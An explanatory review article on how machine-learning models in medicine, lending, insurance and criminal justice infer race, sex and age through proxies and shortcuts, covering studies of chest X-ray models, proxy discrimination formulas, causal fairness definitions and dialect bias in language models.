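# Race, sex and other sensitive attributes as hidden shortcuts in clinical, financial and legal AI

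## What shortcuts, sensitive attributes and proxies are

A machine-learning model can base its predictions on a person's race, sex, age or ethnicity even when none of these is among its inputs, because images, texts and financial records contain traces of them. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examine the finding that other software can predict a patient's race from the internal values of neural networks that detect disease on chest X-rays. Until 2017, the student lender Earnest scored applicants partly on the loan default rate of the college they had attended. In the *Assurance of Discontinuance* that settled the case, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, which Earnest denies. In *AI generates covertly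 racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models a statement by a hypothetical defendant, without mentioning race in any prompt. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and in 62.1% when it was in standard English.

Race, sex, age and ethnicity are sensitive attributes, which means that law or ethics restricts their use as grounds for decisions. A model is blind if it does not receive the attribute as an input. Blindness guarantees very little because of how models learn.

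### Why a shortcut passes its tests

Training adjusts a model until its answers match the recorded ones, using any pattern that produces the match. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons that need not hold elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) named the phenomenon and illustrated it with a small network that tells stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could solve the task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. It learned to use position, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the layout changed. Tests on images from the original source could not have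 exposed the problem, because all three rules give the right answer on those images.

Something similar happens with real X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia, and from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. A separate network could identify the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from either place. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

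A model can therefore score well at detecting pneumonia by recognising which images come from Mount Sinai. The usual measure for such models is the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives 0.861. The trained network scored 0.931 on new images from both hospitals combined. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's when each set was tested separately, since recognising the hospital doesn't help when all the images come from the same one. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815.

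The clearest evidence comes from training sets that Zech and colleagues built to differ only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When the two training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the score on the training hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Anyone comparing the two models only on the training hospitals would have picked the one that did worse in Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia.

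Testing a model at a new hospital does not reveal every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. *“Shortcuts” Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) lists chest tubes among the known shortcuts. As Zech and colleagues note, such rules may work at every hospital and still fail patients who have not yet been treated. A correlation between race and a diagnosis could likewise hold across a whole country, in which case looking for a drop in performance at a new hospital would be a poor way to detect a model's reliance on it.

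### Four routes into a decision

Race or sex can act as a shortcut in the same way as the hospital, but each attribute can reach the model by different routes. The simplest is as an input, where the data has a column for sex or age and the model reads it. Deleting the column makes the model "blind" to the attribute, an approach called fairness through unawareness.

Removing a sensitive attribute fails because other inputs can stand in for it. A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a sensitive attribute. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, give the name on a résumé as an example. The college default rate used by the lender Earnest may be another. The US Department of Education publishes this rate for each institution, so two graduates of the same college have the same rate, however well each has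 paid their own bills.

In other cases, no single input reveals the attribute, but the model infers it from many inputs together. Ceccon and colleagues mention browsing history; pixels and wording work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges. Dialect also consists of many small choices of grammar and spelling, and newer language models still respond to it. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models tested gave texts in African American English lower ratings for professional tone and for the writer's education.

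Ceccon and colleagues measure how much the inputs together reveal about a sensitive attribute by training a second model to predict it from everything else in the data. They use that model's AUROC as the strength of the proxies, which can be high even when no single column looks suspicious. Auditors also use proxies deliberately. Lenders often do not record race, so auditors checking for disparities can estimate it from a person's surname and address using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

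The remaining route is through the answers that the model learns to reproduce. Police arrest more people in some neighbourhoods than in others for the same conduct, and doctors miss more illness in patients with poor access to care, so records of arrests and diagnoses are biased against certain groups. Often the recorded quantity is a proxy target, which developers use because it is easier to obtain than the quantity that matters. For example, they may use the cost of a patient's care in place of how ill the patient is. A model can predict a proxy target very accurately and still be wrong, for one group, about the quantity it replaces.

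Biased labels do the most harm when the inputs also contain proxies for group membership. If the inputs carried no trace of the group, the model would give both groups the same spread of scores, however biased the labels were. Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues are consistent with this. Using seven datasets, they removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, changed that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, or strengthened and weakened the proxies, and always tested on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than the field usually assumes, and far less than combining biased labels with proxies.

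### Counting the errors

Harm to a group usually shows up as errors. In an example that covers the standard measures, two groups each have 100 sick and 900 healthy patients, and a model flags some of them as sick.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sick patients flagged, of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Healthy patients flagged, of 900 | 90 | 90 |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
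| Share of flagged patients who are sick | 47% | 40% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The false-negative rate is the share of sick people whom the model misses. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy people whom it flags. False negatives are often the main worry in medicine because a sick person labelled healthy may wait longer for care, as Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. A fairness gap is the difference in an error rate between two groups. Here the gap is 20 percentage points for false negatives and zero for false positives, so the same model can look fair or unfair depending on which error you count.

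A model is well calibrated if its stated risks match how often the outcome occurs, so about 20% of people given a risk of 20% should have the outcome. Suppose the model assigns a risk of 44% to everyone it flags. This is correct for the two groups combined, since 140 of the 320 flagged patients are sick. The true figure is 47% in group A and 40% in group B, so the model is well calibrated overall but miscalibrated for each group.

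### Encoding, use and unfairness

Suppose a model has a fairness gap by race and someone can read race from its internal values. These two facts don't show that the model uses race, or that using race causes the gap.

A deep neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer produces the output from a weighted sum of them. The model encodes a sensitive attribute, such as race, if that attribute can be predicted from the features. To test for this, researchers freeze a model trained to detect disease, replace its final layer and train only the new layer to predict race. The new layer often succeeds, even where people struggle. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, three experienced radiologists tried to identify age, sex and race from 480 chest X-rays, and the model's features encoded more about these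 attributes than the radiologists could see.

But the new layer has its own weights, so Glocker and colleagues argue that its success does not show how the original layer uses the same features. They illustrate this with coloured shapes. To see why this holds, suppose a network produces two features, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently along the same bell curve. Colour depends on their sum, x₁ + x₂, and shape on their difference, x₁ − x₂. A colour classifier needs both features, and a new layer could learn shape perfectly from them. But the colour classifier uses only their sum, which contains no information about their difference. If all the blue objects in the data were crosses and all the orange ones circles, solving one task would also solve the other, and nobody could separate the two tasks.

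A model uses encoded information about an attribute when its output depends on that information. With text, researchers can check this directly with a paired-input test, in which they run the model on two inputs that differ only in a cue to the attribute and compare the outputs. In part of their study, Hofmann and colleagues did this with tweets in African American English and translations of the same tweets into standard English. Researchers can't change only the race in an X-ray, so they have to intervene on the features instead.

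In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the part of the models' features that a linear formula could predict from a patient attribute. They then retrained a simple classifier on what was left and measured how far its AUROC for ten chest findings fell. Sex was the most strongly encoded attribute, with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001. Removing race, which was encoded at 0.83, lowered it by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict from the features, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.018, more than any other attribute they tested. The AUROC for findings differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, dozens of times more than the race signal contributed. I would not conclude that X-ray models ignore race, because the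 method removes only linear information, and a more flexible network could still predict race from the remaining features with an AUROC of 0.91.

A model that uses a sensitive attribute is also not necessarily unfair, because age and sex can be real causes of disease. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of breast cancer, which is more common in women, and hereditary hair loss, which is more common in men. A model that ignored sex might diagnose both less well. But relying on sex can harm unusual patients, such as men with breast cancer.

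Brown and colleagues therefore redefine a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that "does not considerably improve performance" but "affects fairness". Their concern is with effects that make fairness worse while adding little accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues instead identify a shortcut by its failure on new data. A rule that relies on age could work at every new hospital and still be a shortcut under Brown and colleagues' definition. Whoever runs the test must also decide what counts as "considerably", so two hospitals could reach different conclusions about the same model. Brown and colleagues treat race as a social construct, not a biological cause, and think any use of it is likely to be a shortcut.

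One of Brown and colleagues' own models shows why the distinction matters. It classified skin conditions and encoded age strongly, and the patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest. Its accuracy on acne differed by up to 53% per decade of age. These findings were consistent with a shortcut, but when the researchers trained many versions with stronger or weaker encoding of age, fairness did not change systematically (a correlation of −0.18, p = 0.07). This result doesn't rule out a weak effect, but age encoding does not look like the main cause of the unequal accuracy. They suggest other causes, including conditions that look different in different patients and labels of uneven quality, and removing age from the model would fix neither.

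### Two legal categories

Disparate treatment is discrimination in which a protected characteristic, or a deliberate stand-in for it, is a reason for the decision. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face produces an unjustified difference in outcomes.

A proxy that nobody chose for its link to race fits disparate impact far more easily than disparate treatment, so the current dispute in US credit law matters here. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rule on equal credit opportunity with effect from 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in its guide *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The firm says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading. On 29 October, two organisations represented by the National Consumer Law Center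 and the Legal Defense Fund sued over the rule, according to the center's announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

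## Theory: how a model recovers an attribute it was never given

A model that is not given race or sex can still infer them by combining inputs that each reveal almost nothing about either. Ordinary training then tends to make the model use that information, even if nobody intended it to.

### How weak proxies add up

Suppose two groups are equally large, and each person's file contains yes/no features that each match the person's group 60% of the time. Suppose also that the features are independent of one another within each group. A guess based on one feature is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over 25 features is right about 85% of the time, and a vote over 101 features about 98%.

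The vote becomes more accurate as features are added because the correct group's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of features, while the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of the number. With 25 features, the expected lead is 5 votes and its standard deviation is also about 5, so chance often reverses the result. With 101 features, the expected lead is about 20 votes and the standard deviation is only about 10.

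*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), notes that visits to the website Pinterest had a small correlation with being female in the United States. This weak proxy can't identify anyone's gender by itself, but a browsing history contains many such features, which together can. The chapter also imagines a start-up that predicts income from DNA. DNA carries information about ancestry, which correlates with income in the US, so the model would come to rely on ancestry even though nobody designed it to, and deleting a few genetic markers would not prevent this.

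Real features are correlated, so the gain from combining them is smaller. People who visit one website often visit similar ones, so the tenth such visit adds little information to the first nine. If every pair of features has a correlation of just 0.1 within each group, a vote over 101 of them is right only about 73% of the time, roughly what nine independent features would achieve. Adding more such features would never raise the accuracy much past 74%.

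How much the inputs together reveal about a sensitive attribute varies widely between datasets. In the eight cases that Ceccon and colleagues measured, the AUROC for predicting the attribute ranged from 0.68 for ethnicity in a census-based employment dataset to 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays. The second lowest was 0.69, for ethnicity in a set of criminal records.

Checks that examine one input at a time fail when a model recovers an attribute by combining many inputs. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a stricter check than the correlations that lenders often use. Sharma works for the lending platform Upstart, which funded the research and has patent applications pending on the method. The check measures how much each range of an input's values raises the odds that a person belongs to a given group, and flags the input if the odds rise by a chosen factor, such as 19. This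 catches proxies that an average misses. In one synthetic dataset, a feature had an AUROC of only 0.52 for group membership, yet in a narrow range of its values, 91% of people belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population.

A feature that matches the group 60% of the time multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so it easily passes the threshold test. Eight such features, if independent and all pointing the same way, multiply the odds by about 26 (1.5⁸), though each would still pass. Sharma acknowledges that several inputs can each stay below the threshold and jointly reveal the group.

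Deleting the most obvious proxies is not enough either. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) describes classifiers trained on census income data without the sensitive attributes or the inputs most correlated with them. These classifiers were less accurate, and some discrimination remained because the data still contained non-linear proxies. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) recounts a dilemma identified by the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. Inputs that reveal group membership are often also relevant to the decision, so removing them all makes decisions less accurate for everyone.

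### Why training puts the recovered attribute to use

To see why a model would use an attribute that it can recover, consider the best possible blind prediction. For each possible file x, this is the share of people with that file who have the outcome, written P(Y | x). No other score has a smaller squared error, so a model trained for accuracy approximates it. If the people who share a file belong to different groups, the share is an average of the groups' own rates:

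P(Y | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) · P(Y | x, a)

Here P(a | x) is the probability that a person with file x belongs to group a, and P(Y | x, a) is the risk for members of that group with that file. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives the equivalent formula for insurance prices and calls the effect proxy discrimination. The group probability enters the prediction without anyone programming a step to estimate it, because the training outcomes come from a mixture of groups that differs from file to file.

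Suppose a lender has many applicants with identical files, of whom 20% are women with a true default risk of 10% and 80% are men with a true risk of 20%. The best score that doesn't use sex is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%. It overstates the women's risk by 8 percentage points and understates the men's by 2. Because the score is correct for the applicants as a whole, a check of overall calibration would not reveal these errors.

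Now keep each sex's risk the same and change only the mix of people who share a file:

| Women among applicants with the same file | Blind score | Error for women (points) | Error for men (points) | Score with fixed equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 18% | +8 | −2 | 15% |
| 50% | 15% | +5 | −5 | 15% |
| 80% | 12% | +2 | −8 | 15% |

The blind score falls as the share of women among applicants with similar files rises, even though each applicant's risk stays the same. A lender that rejects applicants who score above 15% would turn away a woman with a file typical of men (risk 10%, score 18%) and accept a man with a file typical of women (risk 20%, score 12%).

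Stronger proxies shrink these errors. If the file revealed sex perfectly, the blind model would score women at 10% and men at 20%, as would a model given sex as an input. Removing sex from the inputs therefore doesn't stop the model from distinguishing between men and women when the proxies are strong, and it makes the scores wrong for each sex when they are weak. *Classification* states the general result that the best score is well calibrated within any group that the inputs identify, and usually miscalibrated within a group that they do not.

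*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) reports that gender-blind tools for predicting reoffending tend to overestimate women's risk. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) built a blind credit model for *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, and it overstated the risk of women and understated the risk of Black borrowers.

*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) points out that hiding applicants' group membership from a lender can even hurt both groups and the lender. Suppose that 95% of renters and 65% of owners in group A repay their loans, while in group B 65% of renters and 95% of owners do. Each group makes up half of the renters and half of the owners, and the bank lends only when the chance of repayment is above 90%. If the bank knew each applicant's group, it could lend to group A's renters and group B's owners. Without that information, it would estimate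 an 80% chance of repayment for every applicant and lend to nobody.

The group probability drops out of the formula when people with the same file have the same risk whatever their group. In an example from Lindholm and colleagues, an insurer observes two independent characteristics, X₁ and X₂, which have correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 with a protected attribute. The expected claim equals X₁ regardless of the attribute, so the best blind price is also X₁. That price makes no use of X₂, even though X₂ nearly reveals the attribute. A file can therefore strongly encode an attribute without leading to proxy discrimination. Lindholm and colleagues regard this price as uncontroversial for insurance, and were puzzled to find that it fails all three of the most popular group-fairness criteria.

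Biased labels create a difference in recorded risk where there may be no real one, and the group probabilities then determine whose predictions it affects. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped all of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels, people in that group who merited a favourable prediction got one less often. In census income data, where the other inputs predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.93, the gap between men and women grew from 8 to 55 percentage points. In the employment data, where ethnicity was hard to recover, the gap grew only from 5 to 9 points, which was not statistically significant. But the advantaged group also got fewer favourable predictions, as the formula implies for a model that can't tell the groups apart. Because the two datasets differ in other ways too, the better evidence is that the effect also weakened within each dataset as the researchers removed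 the strongest proxies one by one.

### Breaking the link, and testing for it

Insurance mathematicians have proposed replacing P(a | x) with fixed weights that are the same for every file. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the usual choice, each group's share of all policyholders. With equal weights for women and men, everyone in the table above scores 15%. This removes the proxy effect, because the score no longer depends on how closely a file resembles a typical woman's, but the score is 5 points too high for every woman and 5 points too low for every man.

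Calculating the fixed-weight score also requires each group's risk, so developers need to know people's sex or race during training. Guessing these attributes is a poor substitute. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) shows with counterexamples that a model can be fair with respect to the guessed attribute but unfair with respect to the true one.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a test for proxy effects that follows from the same reasoning: fitting a regression without the sensitive attribute, then adding the attribute and checking whether the weights on the other inputs shift. In the lending example, when the model doesn't have sex as an input, its scores for files shared mostly by men and files shared mostly by women differ by 6 points. Once sex is added, the type of file makes no difference to the score, so the whole 6-point gap came from sex.

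### When the setting changes

Both parts of the formula come from the training data, and either can be wrong elsewhere. Suppose that at one hospital, 30% of group A patients with an ambiguous scan have the disease, compared with 10% of group B patients, perhaps because the hospital sees group A patients later in their illness. A model that can recover the group from the scan learns to score an ambiguous scan at 30% for group A and 10% for group B. At a second hospital, where the true figure is 20% for both groups, the model overstates the risk for group A by 10 percentage points and understates it for group B by the same amount.

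If 100 patients from each group have ambiguous scans at the second hospital, and it follows up every patient who scores above 25%, it will follow up all 100 from group A and none from group B, finding 20 cases and missing 20. The average score is 20%, which matches the true rate, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem. Tests at the first hospital would not reveal it either, because the scores of 30% and 10% are correct there.

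The size of the error depends on how well the scan reveals the group. If the model could identify the group with only 90% certainty, its scores would be 28% and 12%, and its errors would be 8 points. If the scan carried no information about the group and the two groups were equally common, the model would score everyone at 20% and happen to be right at the second hospital.

A model can also fail when each group's risk stays the same and only the mix of groups changes. The lender's 18% score is right on average where 20% of the applicants with that file are women. At another lender, where half of them are women, the correct blind score is 15%. Lindholm and colleagues observe that protected and permitted characteristics can likewise be related quite differently among two insurers' customers, even with correlations of opposite sign.

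### Causal accounts of proxy discrimination

None of this explains why the risk differs between groups, and the reason often matters for whether a difference is unfair. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) retells a well-known case from the 1970s, in which Berkeley's graduate programmes admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to the competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Whether Berkeley discriminated depends partly on whether the choice of department is an acceptable explanation, and admission figures alone can't settle that. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that statistics about who got what cannot determine whether an attribute influences a prediction directly or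 only through variables that people accept as legitimate.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define fairness by asking what the model would have predicted for the same person with a different race. The analyst first writes down a causal model, a set of equations that compute each observed variable from its causes and from unobserved background factors U. The analyst then infers a person's background factors from their actual file, changes the person's race, and recalculates everything that race influences. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if its distribution stays the same:

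P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The left side leaves the person's race at its actual value a, and the right side changes it to a′. Both sides condition on the person's actual file.

In one of their examples, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. If the insurer uses a blind model that includes car colour, it unjustifiably charges them more. Among owners of red cars, members of this race are the safer drivers, so the insurer makes the same kind of error as the lender who overstated women's risk. Adding race as an input solves the problem in a linear model, which can subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race and keep the part that comes from aggression.

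Kusner and colleagues prove that any prediction built only on factors that race does not influence is counterfactually fair. Race influences most recorded inputs, so the analyst usually has to estimate hidden factors such as aggression. The estimates are only as good as the equations used to make them, and Kusner and colleagues concede that specifying those equations requires strong assumptions.

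The definition is easy to misread. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) says that the decision should stay the same if a person's race differed, "provided all other attributes remain constant". Taken literally, every model that isn't given race passes, because none of its inputs change. In Kusner and colleagues' version, the driver might have owned a blue car if their race had been different, so the insurer fails even though it isn't given race.

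Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish race itself from the proxies an algorithm receives, such as a name or a person's appearance. One of their criteria requires that changing only the proxies, which the analyst chooses, have no effect on the decision. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) writes this as P(Y | do(R = r)) = P(Y | do(R = r′)), where Y is the decision, R is a proxy and "do" means setting its value rather than observing it. Researchers can intervene this way on text, and Hofmann and colleagues came close when they translated tweets from one dialect into another.

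Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes a "benevolent viewpoint" in which an influence of race on the decision counts as acceptable unless the analyst has marked a variable along its path as a proxy. This works for a name on a résumé but works badly for 101 features that each match the group 60% of the time, because nobody would think to mark any of them.

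The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz explain proxy discrimination by how it improves a model's predictions, which requires no causal diagram. In their 2020 article *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, they argue that a sophisticated model that is not given a characteristic "will identify and use any available data that even partially proxies" for it. *Private Again* (2026) quotes this passage and lists location, spending patterns and family medical history as examples. The blind-prediction formula supports the argument only if the characteristic still predicts the outcome once the model has the other inputs. In Lindholm and colleagues' insurance example it does not, and the model does not use the near-perfect proxy.

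A much narrower definition, which Sharma traces to the US Federal Reserve, counts an input as a proxy only if its link to the group is the sole reason it predicts the outcome. The type of file in the lending example qualifies because it makes no difference to the prediction once sex is an input. The length of a credit history probably does not, since it can help predict repayment apart from what it reveals about the applicant's age. Sharma objects that, under this definition, the same input can be a proxy in one prediction task but not in another, however much it reveals about the group.

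### Whether race can be switched

Counterfactual fairness assumes that it makes sense to change a person's race or sex and work out the consequences. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this. They dispute modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram is a separate mechanism that an analyst can alter without changing the others. In the usual diagram of the Berkeley case, one arrow runs from sex to admission, another from sex to choice of department, and a third from department to admission. To isolate the direct effect of sex, the analyst imagines that everyone applies to the mathematics department, then compares admissions when every form states "male" with admissions when every form states "female".

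Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that causal diagrams treat sex as an inherent trait, like shoe size, that causes social facts outside itself. In their view, many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman in a particular society. Without them, only a physical feature remains, and treating people differently because of it would be merely irrational or mean. Sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong, they say, because of the social meaning of sex. They would replace causal diagrams with diagrams of what makes up a social group, and then argue openly about which ways of treating that group are unfair.

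The main replies predate the objection. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed this approach to causation, and the philosopher Clark Glymour hold that a cause can be real even if nobody can manipulate it. That answers the complaint that no experimenter can change a person's sex, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is conceptual. They think sex fails to meet the philosopher James Woodward's requirement that distinct mechanisms be independently changeable, at least in principle.

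*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal models more modestly, on the grounds that they make the assumptions behind judgements of fairness explicit. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept a similar point. They chose to criticise causal diagrams because the diagrams show most clearly what their users assume about race and sex.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see the same mistake in talk of proxies and in most interpretations of audit studies, experiments in which matched applicants differ only in a cue such as a name. In their view, replacing the name and leaving the rest of a file alone does not avoid the problem. If changing the dialect changes a model's verdict, the experiment still shows that the verdict depends on dialect. Their argument casts doubt on the further claim that the experiment has isolated the effect of race from everything that goes with it.

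The objection does not affect the blind-prediction formula, which requires only a record of each person's group and outcome. We can find that a score of 18% overstates a female applicant's risk without imagining her as a man. The objection is most serious for attempts to divide a gap into fair and unfair parts by tracing arrows in a causal diagram. At Berkeley, such a diagram can separate rejections due to a department's treatment of women from rejections due to women applying to more competitive departments. But if those choices were part of what being a woman meant at the time, the diagram cannot show that the resulting rejections had nothing to do with sex.

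## Experiments on medical image models

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On three large US collections of chest X-rays, the networks identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99. They scored 0.96 to 0.98 when tested on a different collection from the one they were trained on. The scores were 0.92 for neck X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Most radiologists had believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray, so few had worried that a model reading X-rays might depend on race.

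The researchers found no simple explanation for the network's ability to predict race from medical images. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, breast density scored 0.54 on the mammograms, and the diagnoses recorded for each chest X-ray scored at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the image network still scored 0.94. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers clipped the brightest pixels, where bone appears. The score stayed at 0.94 or above, though they could not check whether traces of bone remained. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored 0.75, so disease may explain more of the signal than the other tests suggest, unless the balancing left too few images to learn from.

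The signal was spread across the image. A ninth of the image was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. Images of 160 by 160 pixels still gave an AUROC above 0.95, and even a grid of 4 by 4 pixels did better than chance. Blurring lowered the AUROC more, to between 0.64 and 0.72. When a filter removed everything except fine texture, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray, but the network could still predict race. Covering one region, as a developer might do with a hospital's metal token, is therefore unlikely to hide race.

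These networks predicted race because the researchers trained them to. The experiments do not show whether or how a diagnostic model would use the same signal. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish any new disparities, but they write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. This claim goes beyond their own experiments and also relies on earlier studies that had found unequal errors.

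### Which patients the models missed

The best known of those studies is by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who trained diagnostic networks on 707,626 chest X-rays from three collections, separately and together. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients a model labels as having no finding. Only one of the collections, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, recorded race. In that collection, the models underdiagnosed women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Underdiagnosis was often higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the models missed more illness in Hispanic women than in white women.

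The groups that the models most often wrongly called healthy were also least often wrongly called ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that mere inaccuracy would have raised both kinds of error, and conclude that the models selectively underdiagnose these patients. That describes the pattern correctly but does not identify its cause, because a well-calibrated model can produce the same pattern. Suppose an ambiguous image means illness in 10% of patients under 20 and in 40% of those over 60. A model that can recognise age and flags everyone with a risk above 25% will miss every ill young patient with that image and wrongly flag every healthy older one. In these collections, far fewer of the patients under 20 were ill, so some of the age gap probably arises in this way. The same explanation would apply to race only if illness rates differed similarly between racial groups.

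Biased labels are another possible cause. Software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. If doctors had overlooked more illness in Black patients, the labels would contain those mistakes too, and the measured rate of missed illness would differ from the true one.

The pattern also varied by hospital. In the NIH collection, the models missed illness more often in men and in patients over 80. The estimate for the oldest group came from only 37 test images, and the NIH's hospital admits patients because researchers are studying their illness, so its patients are not typical. More recent models still have large gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of about 20 percentage points in underdiagnosis between women aged 18 to 40 and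 women over 80.

### Traces of the machine and the clinic

Part of the race signal comes from how hospitals take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by W. Lotter, which found that technical settings such as the view contribute heavily to this signal. The view is the direction of the X-ray beam, which can pass through the chest from behind, usually with the patient standing, or from the front, often because the patient is too ill to leave bed. If patients from one racial group tend to arrive at the hospital more seriously ill, the view carries information about both race and disease. Lotter also reported that correcting for such settings reduced underdiagnosis bias. Another study the paper cites predicted race using only the number of pixels of each shade of grey.

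Gichoya and colleagues could still predict race when all the images came from one type of equipment or one hospital, so differences between scanners cannot fully explain the result. However, view and exposure can vary even on the same machine.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) describes networks that predicted age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, including videos from other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not transfer well between institutions. The networks seemed to predict race indirectly, by predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Standard heart measurements hardly vary by race, which may be why the videos held less information about race than chest X-rays do.

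Developers can look for such traces before training a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit called G-AUDIT, which scores each recorded attribute on utility (how strongly it is associated with the diagnosis) and detectability (how well a model can infer it from the image). An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high.

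They applied the audit to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled as malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original image size were the riskiest attributes, probably because they reveal which camera or clinic produced the picture. The images retained traces of their original size even after the researchers resized and cropped them to the same dimensions. A simulation suggested that a shortcut this useful could lower a model's AUROC by about 0.2 in the worst case. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but had no association with malignancy in this dataset, so using it would not have improved a model's predictions. A model trained on these images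 could still perform badly on dark skin for other reasons, such as too few training examples.

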